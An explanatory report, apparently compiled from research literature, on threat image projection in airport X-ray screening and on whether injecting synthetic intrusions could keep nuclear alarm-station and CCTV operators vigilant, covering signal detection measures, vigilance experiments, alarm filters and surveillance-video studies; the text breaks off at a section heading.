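# Threat image projection and the injection of synthetic events to keep security operators alert

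## How threat image projection works and what an alarm station would borrow

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images that airport security officers inspect on duty, and records whether the officers report them. Airports use it because real bombs almost never pass through a checkpoint, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The inserted pictures give officers more threats to find and give the airport an ongoing record of which ones each officer detects.

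Operators who guard nuclear facilities have a similar problem. They work in a central alarm station, the guarded room that receives a site's intrusion alarms, and may go a whole career without seeing a real attack. Nobody seems to have published a trial of inserting synthetic intrusions into their work. Most experience with the method comes from airports, so its usefulness in an alarm station depends largely on which parts carry over.

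### One event from start to finish

At a cabin-baggage checkpoint, an officer called a screener judges X-ray images of passengers' bags on a monitor. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes the routine at a European airport where 728 screeners were shown about 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) events in four years. A screener logs in under a personal ID, inspects images for about 20 minutes and then rotates to another position. For 2.9 percent of bags, the software picks a threat from a library of about a thousand images and merges it into the picture of the bag at a random position. More than half of the library's images show improvised bombs, and the rest are mainly of guns and knives. The library holds each object from four angles.

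The screener then treats the bag like any other, pressing a button if something looks like a threat and otherwise letting the bag go. If the screener presses the button and the software had inserted an item, it confirms the find and removes the item from the image. The screener then inspects the same bag again, because the passenger's bag could also contain a real weapon. If the screener presses the button and there was no inserted item, the software reports that, and colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. If the screener lets an inserted item pass, the software reports the miss after a set time.

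European Union law requires these steps. The European Commission's (2023) aviation security rules forbid any hint, before the message appears, that an image is coming or has just been shown. The message must not cover the bag and must stay on the screen until the screener clears it. The system must keep each person's responses for at least 12 months, and only authorised people may change its settings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amends the wider rules in 35 places but does not change the TIP provisions.

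A TIP event tests only whether the screener notices the threat in the image and presses the button. Nobody opens the bag to look for the fictional gun, so the event cannot show whether a hand search would have found a real one. Airports test that with covert tests, in which a person tries to bring a real or dummy threat past security unannounced. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs both, and its *Covert Testing* lists TIP alongside trials in which staff carry inert bombs and bomb parts through the checkpoint.

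### Inserted items and inserted bags

The picture in the example above is a fictional threat item, a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat alone that the software merges into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The alternative is a combined threat image, a prerecorded X-ray of an entire bag with the threat inside. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that airports use combined images mainly for hold baggage (checked suitcases) because the screeners often sit in a room away from the luggage. A cabin baggage screener can see the belt and would notice if the monitor showed a bag that was not there. The European Commission therefore allows combined images only where screeners cannot see the bags, and it wants libraries large enough that screeners are unlikely to see the same image twice within a year.

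The choice determines whether an airport can calculate a false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that a screener reports as threats. The airport has to know which bags were harmless, but with fictional threat items, all the other bags are real and their contents are unknown. When a screener presses the button and there was no inserted item, the system logs a "non-TIP alarm", which could be a mistake or the discovery of a real knife. The cabin systems that Hofer and Schwaninger studied also did not log the bags that screeners rightly let pass, so even the number of harmless bags would have been an estimate. Non-TIP alarm rates ranged from 0 to 19 percent across 333 cabin screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger inferred that people differ in how readily they raise the alarm. This inference is probably right, given that the data cover seven months of bags.

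Their hold-baggage data did not have this problem. Police experts had chosen 64 bombs, X-ray specialists had paired each with eight bags of graded difficulty, and the library also held every bag without its bomb. Half of the inserted images were therefore known to be harmless, so any alarm on one of them was definitely false. Combined images also keep difficulty constant, because the same bomb always lies in the same place in the same bag, whereas a fictional item may land on bare fabric or behind a laptop. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest partly fixing the problem for cabin baggage by recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the non-TIP alarms. This would work only if someone logged the result of every search.

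An alarm station operator works more like a hold-baggage screener than like the officer at the belt, because the operator sees the site mostly through screens. A designer could in principle insert complete prerecorded alarms, including harmless ones, and measure a proper false alarm rate, as long as the live view of the same zone did not reveal that the alarm was recorded.

### Measuring detection

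*Prevalence* is the share of inspected items or alarms that contain a target, real or synthetic. It was 2.9 percent at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, and almost all of those targets were synthetic. The *hit rate* is the share of targets that the operator reports, so an operator who finds 80 of 100 inserted bombs has a hit rate of 80 percent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the operator reports, so 10 reports on 100 harmless bags make a rate of 10 percent. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, which the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

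*Sensitivity* and *criterion* take a little longer. Sensitivity is how well a person tells targets from harmless items, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, estimates both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

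Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose one screener has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, while another has 90 and 20. Both have a d′ of 2.12, so they are equally good at telling bombs from harmless items. The criterion is +0.22 for the first, who is more cautious about reporting a threat, and −0.22 for the second, who reports more readily. An airport that ranked its staff by hit rate alone would put the second screener ahead and overlook the fact that this person sends twice as many harmless bags to be searched.

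What injection could achieve depends on why operators miss more targets over time. According to the National Academies, this vigilance decrement is often a shift in criterion, with sensitivity unchanged. People learn that targets are rare and start to demand more evidence before they report one. Sensitivity seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals or monitoring a fast stream of events.

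In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, Fobes and McAnulty (1995) based their case for TIP on the effect of screeners' expectations. A screener who never sees a bomb stops expecting one and raises the criterion. The resulting misses make bombs seem even rarer, and detection may keep falling. Inserted threats should keep screeners expecting bombs. But if the insertions only lowered the criterion, screeners would find more bombs and also raise more false alarms. Fobes and McAnulty therefore also required a rise in d′, which they expected practice and immediate feedback to produce.

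Fobes and McAnulty acknowledged one gap in the argument. Most laboratory studies used watches of an hour or more, while cabin screeners sat at the monitor for 20 to 30 minutes at a time. They therefore put more weight on the weeks and years in which no real threat appears than on fatigue within a session. Experimenters were testing whether a higher expectation of inserted threats improves the detection of real ones long before airports had the software.

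### Where the method came from

The problem became apparent during the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines and missed more of them as the hours passed, although they had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why, and his experiments with a simulated radar display began the laboratory study of vigilance. In 1964 another British psychologist, Donald Broadbent, noted that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

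The idea reached airports through the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, an American law that required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of screening. The agency responded with a programme that combined classroom-style computer training with fictional threats inserted during normal work. When it asked manufacturers for equipment to evaluate, only EG&G Astrophysics agreed to submit a TIP device. Fobes and McAnulty planned the trial for the second half of 1995 at Los Angeles International Airport. Screeners in one terminal would receive up to 24 fictional items a day, and those in another would receive none. The cycle was already close to the present one, including the step in which the item vanishes so the screener can check the bag again.

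Fobes and Neiderman's patent, *Threat image projection system*, covers both forms of the method, in which either an item is superimposed on a real bag or the whole bag is fictional. An FAA test plan for checked baggage lists both inventors among the agency's staff. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that TIP was about to reach American checkpoints. Realism was still an open question, and Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned to compare screeners' performance on real threats, fictional items and combined images.

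### The same cycle in an alarm station

When something disturbs a sensor, an alarm appears on the console in the alarm station, and the operator has to decide what caused it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* explains that the environment or other factors can set off detection systems, so a site must assess whether each alarm is genuine. The operator can look at the zone through a camera, ideally with an instant replay of the moment the alarm tripped. Officers in a guard tower can look directly, or a patrol can go to the spot. If the cause is an animal or the wind, the operator clears the alarm as a nuisance alarm. If it is an intruder, the operator calls the response force, which learns from the same assessment how many people are coming, where they are and how they are armed.

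The airport cycle maps onto this chain fairly closely. The right-hand column below is a design, which no site is known to have tried.

| Step | TIP at a checkpoint | Synthetic event in an alarm station |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bag enters the scanner | A sensor trips, or software imitates one that has |
| Insertion | Software merges a threat into the bag's image, or shows a whole prerecorded bag | Software merges an intruder into the camera video, or plays a whole prerecorded alarm |
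| Judgement | The screener presses the threat button or lets the bag pass | The operator declares an intrusion or clears the alarm |
| Message | The screener learns at once of a hit, and after a time limit of a miss | The operator learns that the event was synthetic before the response force moves |
| Record | The system stores the response under the screener's ID | The system stores the response and what happened to the alarm on its way to the operator |
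| Second look | The screener inspects the bag again without the item | The operator reviews the true video of the zone for the same period |

A screener looks at every bag, whereas an alarm operator looks mainly at what the sensors have already flagged. The operator therefore does more sorting than searching, and prevalence means the share of alarms, not of hours, that contain an intruder. A screener can also stop the belt to take a second look, but an operator cannot pause what is happening at the perimeter, so the risk in the last row of the table hardly exists at airports.

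### What a filter changes

A site with many nuisance alarms may use an alarm filter, a machine-learning model that processes alarms before they reach the operator. It suppresses the alarms it classes as harmless, or ranks alarms so that the most likely intrusions come first. A filter miss is a real or synthetic intrusion that the model suppresses. Filter misses do not affect the operator's hit rate, which counts only the targets that reached the screen, so an operator could score 100 percent even if the filter suppressed real intrusions.

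The filter also raises the proportion of alarms that contain a target. In a shift with 200 nuisance alarms and two synthetic intrusions injected after the filter, 2 of 202 alarms contain a target when the filter is off, or about 1 percent. If the filter removes 150 of the nuisance alarms, the proportion rises to 2 in 52, or nearly 4 percent, with the same injection settings. A manager who compared hit rates from before and after the filter was installed would therefore be comparing operators who had different expectations of seeing a target.

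Aviation already uses a similar filter. Auto-clear software assesses every X-ray image and can pass simple ones without showing them to a screener. The European Commission forbids it to clear any image that contains a TIP threat. This rule makes sense for judging screeners, because every inserted threat reaches a person, but it also means TIP results don't measure how often the software would have cleared a threat. The Commission sets the software's performance requirements in a separate decision. An alarm station that copied the rule would need another way to find its filter's misses.

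### Three purposes, three designs

An injection programme can be used to keep operators alert, measure their performance, or test the filter. The airport version tries to do the first two together, with visible compromises.

To keep operators alert, events must come often enough that operators keep expecting an intruder, and feedback must follow promptly. The events can vary in difficulty and differ between operators. This practice on the job is also valuable as training. The European Commission lets TIP replace classroom or computer training for X-ray screeners if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of working hours on the equipment.

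Measuring operators' performance has stricter requirements. Each operator has to judge enough events of known and comparable difficulty, and some of the events must be harmless so that sensitivity can be separated from criterion. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that TIP software that selects items at random gives every screener a different test. That does little harm when the scores only guide practice, but Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP results, and the European Union prescribes extra training for those who fall below a threshold.

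To test the filter, the station has to inject synthetic events before they reach it. The events also have to resemble real intrusions very closely, because the filter's model may react to traces of editing that no person would see. The useful figure is the end-to-end detection rate, which is the share of all injected events, including those the filter suppresses, that end in a correct response from the operator.

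These demands conflict. Frequent injections may keep operators alert, but they also shift the criterion, so the resulting scores measure operators who expect intruders and may overstate how well the same operators would do in a quiet month. Events injected before the filter may never reach the operator's screen, so if a site relied on them for alertness, the amount of practice its operators got would depend on what the filter let through.

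## Deciding whether injected events will improve detection of real ones

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Wilkinson gave people an hour-long listening task with only eight real signals, and they detected 40 percent of them. When he added 40 artificial signals that sounded the same and gave full feedback, they detected 90 percent of the real ones. His other conditions show how much of this improvement depended on the feedback and on how closely the artificial signals resembled the real ones.

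Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes an experiment in which listeners had to distinguish 0.37-second tone pulses from 0.5-second ones over white noise. They attended one session a day for five days. Three sessions had no artificial signals, and the other two included them under one of four conditions.

| Condition | Real signals detected |
|---|---|
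| No artificial signals | 40% |
| 40 identical signals, no feedback | 47% |
| 40 dissimilar signals, full feedback | 62% |
| 40 identical signals, reduced feedback | 72% |
| 40 identical signals, full feedback | 90% |

As far as the listeners without feedback could tell, the task simply contained six times as many signals. That alone gained them seven percentage points. Full feedback on the same signals was worth another 43. The dissimilar signals were pulses of 0.66 seconds, and even with full feedback they did much less good than identical ones. (Reece ranks these two conditions the other way round, but Wilkinson's own percentages contradict that.)

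False reports also went up when there were artificial signals. Wilkinson concluded that his listeners had become less strict about what they counted as a signal, so some of the rise in the hit rate from 40 to 90 percent came from that change, but we can't tell how much from the hit rates alone.

The rate of artificial signals was also very high. Forty an hour would be 320 in an eight-hour shift, and no alarm station could run that many synthetic intrusions alongside its real work.

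### Sonar operators

Sonar monitoring is closer to alarm monitoring than a tone test is. Arrabito, Abel and Lam report in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* that a typical watch lasts two to three hours on a helicopter and eight to twelve on a ship or submarine. Days or weeks can pass without a target.

Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, ran four experiments in which they injected signals into a sonar watch and gave people feedback on their performance. In all four, injection and feedback markedly shortened the time people took to detect a target, which was the main measure, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced system, confirmed the result.

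Mackie and colleagues showed that the higher signal rate could not explain the whole improvement, which agrees with Wilkinson's poor result without feedback. Using signal detection analysis, they found that people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target and had also become more efficient at detecting one. People also spent significantly more time looking at the search display. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised and reported most of them as mistakes.

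Two of these benefits may be smaller in an alarm station. A sonar operator who looks away can miss a faint trace altogether, whereas an alarm alerts the operator to check the screen, so inattention is less of a problem. A sonar operator can also easily withdraw a mistaken report, but in an alarm station the response force may already be moving by then.

### Smaller effects and one null result

Reece found a smaller effect with far fewer added events. Students watched lines flash up for an hour and pressed a button whenever a line was 3.1 centimetres long instead of 3. For a few who could not see the difference, the target was 3.2. The first of three groups of ten had four targets in each quarter of an hour, and its hit rate fell significantly between the first quarter and the last. The second group's targets rose to seven in the third quarter and ten in the fourth. The third group had the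 same four real targets per quarter as the first, plus three artificial ones in the third quarter and five in the fourth. The artificial targets were slightly longer than the real ones, and the students had to recognise and ignore them.

Detection did not decline significantly in the second or third group. Sensitivity stayed roughly level in all three groups. The criterion became steadily stricter in the first group, whereas in the other two it rose slightly early on and then held steady. Eight artificial targets in an hour, a fifth of Wilkinson's number, therefore seem to have been enough to stop the decline, but they did not raise detection above its starting level.

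The experiment was too small to settle much. With four real targets per quarter, one miss changes a student's hit rate by 25 percentage points. Average d′ in the third group fell from 2.40 to 2.12. That drop is within the margin of error for ten people, but it could also reflect a real loss of sensitivity.

Two other experiments in the same thesis suggest that some operators may have little decline to correct. When students repeated a listening task on five consecutive days, detection in the control groups fell during each of the first three sessions but held up during the last two, apparently because of practice. In a later experiment, students who could tell the lines apart 90 percent of the time kept up their performance for an hour, while those who could do so 75 percent of the time declined steeply. An experienced operator with a clear picture of the perimeter may be more like the students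 at 90 percent. Reece acknowledges, though, that other experimenters had found declines even among people who began at about that level.

The null result in Reece's review comes from Baker and O'Hanlon, who in 1968 used a 90-minute task of spotting changes in brightness. They used an unusual artificial signal, a second display beside the main one that lit up occasionally. Average detection did not differ significantly between the three groups that had the second display and the group that did not. Two of the groups did catch more of the signals that came just after the display lit up, but in those groups two signals always followed it, so it effectively announced them. Reece suspects that the rate was also too low, since in two groups the display came on only once every half-hour. Budin, however, found in 1965 that a few dummy signals steadied performance and a large number made the decline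 worse.

### How rarity changes a search

In the experiments described so far, people mostly waited for a signal and decided whether they had noticed it. A screener or an alarm operator has to search a picture, and psychologists have separately studied how people search when targets are rare.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments on how target prevalence affects search. A typical experiment compares a prevalence of 2 percent with one of 50 percent. When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that no target is present. This is the prevalence effect, and in signal detection terms it looks like a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

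Eye-tracking shows that people also search differently when targets are rare. They look at fewer of the objects in each picture, take longer to reach the target and are more likely to look straight at it without recognising it. Donnelly and colleagues think that showing searchers where they have and have not looked is unlikely to help. An alarm operator with the same habits would clear a video clip before looking at all of it, and telling them to be more suspicious might not be enough.

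Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who did much of the research on prevalence, found a partial remedy in 2007. They gave people short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback, separated by periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The bursts helped people keep a more suitable criterion during those periods. An alarm station could run the bursts away from live alarms, in a simulator or at the start of a shift.

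In two older experiments that Reece reviews, Colquhoun and Baddeley trained people on targets that made up either 18 or 2 percent of events, then tested them at one of the two rates. Those who had trained on frequent targets detected more in the test, which supports the idea of bursts. But performance fell most steeply during the test among people whose target rate had changed since training. The benefit of a burst at eight in the morning may therefore have worn off by noon, and Wolfe's results are encouraging mainly because the bursts were repeated.

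### Professional screeners and the prevalence effect

Most of these experiments used students. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested the effect on 71 working screeners. Each took an hour-long simulated screening test twice, three to five weeks apart. One version had a gun, knife or bomb in one of every eight bags, and the other had one in half the bags.

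The screeners reported more threats when threats were common, but they also reported more harmless bags. Buser had told them how common threats would be, but this did not produce the full effect. Over the first 20 minutes or so, their false alarm rate rose in the version with many threats and fell in the version with few, and after that their criterion remained stable. They apparently had to experience the prevalence before they acted on it. If a supervisor tells operators to expect an intruder and they then get 200 alarms caused by animals and wind, the effect of the warning will probably fade.

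The experiment does not show what a realistic injection rate would achieve. Its lower prevalence, 12.5 percent, was more than four times the 2.9 percent that TIP produced at the European airport in the previous section. Donnelly and colleagues similarly note that TIP makes threats more common but still rare. They also note that passengers keep bringing other banned items, such as liquids, so screeners get regular practice at finding something. Alarm operators probably get less of this practice.

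A station with 200 nuisance alarms in a shift would need 29 synthetic intrusions to reach a prevalence of 12.5 percent, and 200 to reach 50 percent. Reece's third group is a more useful guide, because detection held up even though real and artificial targets together made up only about 3 percent of the lines in the group's last 15 minutes.

### How much screeners decline during a session

If screeners' detection hardly declines while they are at the monitor, injecting events cannot improve it much by preventing a decline. Buser notes that the 20-minute limit on European screeners' sessions probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of X-ray screening.

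In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez analysed threat image projection results from an international airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by 2 percentage points with time at the monitor, but only when screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute. The system could not measure false alarms, so the fall could reflect either a stricter criterion for reporting threats or lower sensitivity to them.

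Screeners in Buser's laboratory study worked for a full hour, and their hit rate did not fall. Ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes made no difference to detection, although the group without breaks reported more distress. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Zurich company that sells training and TIP-analysis software, gives several reasons to interpret these results cautiously. The screeners knew that they were being tested, they all came from one airport, and screening for an hour in a quiet room once or twice is easier than screening for an hour several times a day for months.

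Buser then followed screeners at work for four months. A group of 22 could inspect images in a remote room for up to an hour at a time, or stop earlier if they felt tired. They completed 1,170 sessions of usable length and judged about 250,000 images, of which more than 6,000 contained TIP threats. Their hit rate fell with time only when they judged many images a minute, but at every level of workload they gradually became quicker and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search.

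This pattern differs from the classic vigilance decrement, in which people miss more, raise more false alarms and slow down. Buser favours Rubinstein's 2020 explanation that screeners save effort as the work wears on by switching to a less demanding way of responding. They clear more bags, faster, and miss some threats as a result. This seems plausible, although the reject rate counts all searched bags and is only a rough substitute for false alarms. Screeners could also stop early, and the average session lasted about 35 minutes. This freedom may have hidden some of the decline, because the most tired screeners would have dropped out of the later minutes.

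Differences between screeners explained 9.9 percent of the variation in detection, while time, workload, time of day and the number of days since the study began together explained 1.8 percent.

If alarm station operators behave like these screeners, their performance is most likely to decline when a storm or a faulty sensor floods them with alarms, not during a long, dull night. Synthetic events injected at those busy times would add to the load. The comparison is limited because a shift in an alarm station lasts much longer than an hour, and because these screeners received TIP images throughout, which may partly explain why their performance held up so well.

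### The price of a lower criterion

Much of the evidence so far suggests that injection changes the operator's criterion, which can raise hits only by also raising false alarms. An operator with a sensitivity d′ of 2 and a strict criterion of 1.0 recognises 50 percent of intrusions and wrongly declares 2.3 percent of harmless alarms to be intrusions. If injection lowers the criterion to 0.5 without changing sensitivity, hits rise to 69 percent and false alarms to 6.7 percent.

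| | Criterion 1.0 | Criterion 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions recognised | 50% | 69% |
| Harmless alarms declared intrusions | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Needless responses per 300 harmless alarms | about 7 | about 20 |

If the station handles 300 harmless alarms a week, the operator will call out the response force needlessly nearly 700 more times a year, but the site's chance of recognising an attack will be 19 percentage points higher. That could well be worthwhile at a nuclear facility, particularly if the first response is only a patrol driving out to look. It would be less worthwhile if guards began to respond more slowly after being called out needlessly 20 times in a week.

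Now suppose that injection instead raises sensitivity from 2 to 2.5 while the false alarm rate stays at 2.3 percent. Hits again rise to 69 percent, but with no additional false alarms.

A simple instruction may also lower an operator's criterion. Arrabito and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment by Colquhoun in which people doing a simulated sonar task detected a substantially larger share of targets when told to report anything that resembled a target than when told to report only what they were sure of. A site could give the same instruction in a memo. Injection would have to do better than that, either by making the change last or by improving sensitivity as well.

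The usual formula for d′ can mislead anyone who checks this, because it assumes that the evidence varies as much among threats as among harmless items. In X-ray images, it seems to vary more among threats. Buser estimated that the spread for harmless bags was about 0.65 times the spread for bags with threats. With that ratio, the same rise in false alarms from 2.3 to 6.7 percent would raise hits from 50 to only 63 percent. The ordinary d′ would then drop from 2.0 to about 1.8 with no change in the operator's ability, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that injection had done harm.

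Buser saw this in the real data. The screeners' d′ came out higher when threats were rare, which would mean that they had become both faster and better at finding threats because there were fewer of them. A measure called d<sub>a</sub> corrects for the unequal spreads:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the ratio of the two spreads. In the example with s = 0.65, d<sub>a</sub> is 1.54 both before and after the change of criterion, as it should be. An alarm station would need its own estimate of the ratio, because video of a fence may differ from X-rays of luggage.

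### Three explanations and their predictions

Injection might work by shifting the criterion, by motivating operators through feedback, or by giving them practice at telling intruders from harmless causes. All three would raise the hit rate during an injection programme, but their other effects in an alarm station should differ.

| Explanation | False alarms | After injections stop | Intruders unlike the synthetic ones |
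|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion shift | Rise | Hits and false alarms both drift back down | Operators recognise more of these too |
| Motivation | Change little | The gain fades without the messages | Operators recognise more of these too |
| Practice | Stay level or fall | Much of the gain remains | Operators gain little |

The criterion certainly moved in Reece's students and Buser's screeners, and both Wilkinson and Mackie and colleagues inferred a shift from their own results. But without feedback, Wilkinson's listeners barely improved when signals became six times as common, and they should have improved a good deal if expectation were all that mattered.

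Feedback may make people try harder. The sonar watchers looked at their displays for longer, and Wilkinson's dissimilar signals raised detection by 22 points when paired with full feedback, even though they gave little practice at recognising the real ones. Motivated operators in an alarm station would probably spend longer on each clip before clearing the alarm. If Rubinstein is right that screeners save effort by clearing too readily, an immediate message after a missed synthetic event would show them that this habit makes them miss events.

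However, Arrabito and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiener in which partial feedback produced more false alarms than either full feedback or none. Alarm operators would always have partial feedback, because they would be told about every synthetic event but might never learn whether wind really caused an alarm they had attributed to it.

The case for practice rests partly on the 28-point difference between Wilkinson's dissimilar and identical signals, though some of that could be chance because different people served in the two conditions. Mackie and colleagues found better detection efficiency as well as a lower threshold, and Arrabito and colleagues list target-like artificial signals among the methods that raise sensitivity. Practice also helped in an X-ray experiment by McCarley and colleagues, which Donnelly and colleagues describe. It made people much better at identifying a threat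 once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it in the first place. Part of the improvement applied only to the images they had practised on.

The three probably work together, but it matters which one dominates. If it is practice, the station needs a wide variety of realistic intruders and could do much of the training in a simulator. If it is the criterion, variety matters less and the events have to continue during shifts. A site could find out fairly cheaply by injecting harmless events as well as intrusions to measure false alarms, holding back a few kinds of intruder for later testing, and stopping the programme for a month to see which gains last.

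### Real threats with and without TIP

None of the work described here compares how often screeners catch real weapons with TIP on and with it off. Meuter and Lacherez took their hit rates from TIP itself, as Buser did in the four-month study, so neither could measure detection without it. Buser also found that screeners with high TIP scores did better in covert tests. This supports using TIP to measure screeners' skill, but it does not show that TIP improved that skill, since a skilled screener would do well in both.

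The two-terminal trial that the FAA planned for Los Angeles in 1995 had the right groups, but the test plan contains no detection rates. More than a decade later, Arrabito and colleagues still warned that the methods they reviewed, including signal injection, came from controlled laboratory experiments and had not yet been shown to work in operations.

An airport could run the comparison by switching TIP off in randomly chosen weeks and sending covert testers through both with it on and with it off. To show that TIP raised detection from 70 to 80 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding the effect, the airport would need about 290 covert tests with TIP and 290 without, and somewhat more if the same screeners were tested repeatedly. The European airport that Buser studied carried out 1,194 covert tests in four years, so it could have done enough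 tests in about two years. An alarm station that held two such tests a month would need 24 years, so several sites would have to pool their results.

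## What happened when inserted targets were tried on surveillance video

Watching surveillance video is more like an alarm operator's job than inspecting luggage is. Researchers have been inserting targets into such video since at least 2003. Two experiments tested whether the inserted targets helped people notice real events, and neither found a significant benefit. Both used footage of diamond processing, in which the real events were small and quick, so the results may not apply to watching a perimeter fence.

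### The Home Office proposal

The UK Home Office's Scientific Development Branch used to test operators of closed-circuit television (CCTV) by showing them recorded video. The operators knew they were being tested, so they probably concentrated harder than usual. In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) therefore called for a test that could run throughout a normal control-room shift and give managers realistic performance data. They proposed adapting threat image projection (TIP) by superimposing threat images on the live camera feed at random.

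Donald (2011) reports in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* that Neil and colleagues inserted arbitrary objects, such as dogs and numbers. Neil and colleagues compared how often people spotted these objects with different arrangements of monitors. They did not measure whether the same people noticed real incidents, so a high score did not show that someone would have seen a burglar.

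### Almost four hours of video

In 2003, Andrew and colleagues measured the detection of real incidents in an experiment that Donald describes. Participants watched realistic surveillance footage from the diamond industry for three hours and 49 minutes, with three short breaks. One group also saw inserted objects, including simple shapes and still figures of people, some in postures that suggested theft.

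After the first 70 minutes, people with and without the inserted objects had similar scores. The group with the objects did slightly better in the second 70 minutes and then got worse in the third, but the objects made no statistically significant difference. Another group watched the video twice, two months apart, with objects in only one session, and showed the same rise and fall. Average performers seemed to gain more in the second period than strong or weak ones, but this difference was not significant either.

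Donald suggests that looking for the inserted objects added to people's workload and eventually tired them. That is plausible, since X-ray screeners work far shorter turns at the monitor. But the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and because different kinds of object were mixed together, it was impossible to tell whether one kind had helped while another distracted.

### Donald's experiment

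Donald separated the two kinds of object. The 73 participants included 29 specialists, whose employers used cameras mainly to look for suspicious behaviour, and 13 general control-room operators, who mostly responded to alarms. The other 31 were students with no surveillance experience.

Each participant watched a 90-minute video of a diamond processing plant. The video combined real footage with scenes played by professional actors and contained 18 target behaviours, six in each half-hour. These were small movements associated with theft, such as picking something up or flicking it away with a broom. Each lasted two seconds at most, and participants could not replay the video. They called out what they saw, and a research assistant wrote it down with the time.

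Donald used a computer test of observation skills to form three comparable groups. One group saw no inserted objects. Another saw 12 arbitrary shapes, such as a circle, a fish or a leaf. The third saw 12 photographs of models in the plant's work clothes performing the target behaviours. Each object appeared abruptly and vanished after four seconds, and none overlapped with a real target. The shapes group only had to say "shape", the photographs group had to say "picture" and name the behaviour, and nobody received feedback.

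| | No objects | Arbitrary shapes | Related photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 26 | 23 |
| Real targets found, out of 18 | 9.25 | 8.50 | 9.26 |
| False alarms in 90 minutes | 11.96 | 12.15 | 11.61 |
| Score on inserted objects, out of 24 | – | 21.31 | 21.83 |

Both groups that saw inserted objects earned about 90 percent of the points available for them, but they found only about half the real targets, about the same as the group that saw no insertions. False alarms also hardly differed, so the insertions do not seem to have made people more willing to report a theft. *CCTV*, a later article on the experiment in *Security Journal*, also reports no statistically significant effect.

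The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. The average scores with photographs and without objects were almost identical, but individual scores varied so much that the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 targets either way, or 12 percentage points. That rules out a large improvement but not a gain of seven points, which is what Wilkinson's listeners got from artificial signals without feedback.

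Some participants' performance did decline in a way that the inserted objects could have prevented. The students and general operators found significantly fewer targets after the first half-hour, whether or not they saw inserted objects. The specialists maintained their performance for an hour and then improved, possibly because they could see from the clock on the monitor that the session was nearly over. These opposite patterns help explain why *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, a paper on the same participants, reports no decline for the 42 working operators as a whole.

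### Noticing an insertion and recognising a theft

Inserted objects would be a useful test of operators only if the people who spot more of them also spot more real incidents. In Donald's experiment, the correlation between the two scores was 0.08, close to zero.

This may be partly because the inserted objects were too easy to spot. When almost everyone scores about 90 percent, a test can't separate good observers from poor ones. The two groups also had only 49 people in total, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, though even a correlation that high would be a weak basis for judging an individual operator.

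Accuracy scores on the skills test that Donald had used to form the groups correlated much better with the number of real targets found, at 0.51 to 0.56 among the 42 working operators. In a study sponsored by the UK government, a version of the test adapted for X-ray screeners had a correlation of 0.59 with their TIP scores. TIP at airports therefore seems to draw on a similar search skill, whereas Donald's participants could notice a fish in the middle of a diamond plant without searching.

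*Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026), a study of brain activity, draws the same distinction. In some of its tasks, participants watched for a circle that faded faintly over a video. Spotting the circle showed that they were monitoring that part of the screen, but not necessarily that they were following the content. Someone absorbed in the video could also miss the circle and seem inattentive. As one remedy, the study proposes asking about the content afterwards, for instance how many times the performer turned round. Alarm operators already answer such a question when they have to say what caused an alarm.

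Donald concludes that employers should not use scores on inserted objects to manage CCTV operators' performance unless they have shown that the scores predict how well operators detect real events. This seems right, and an alarm station would have to collect that evidence itself.

### False alarms and what operators thought

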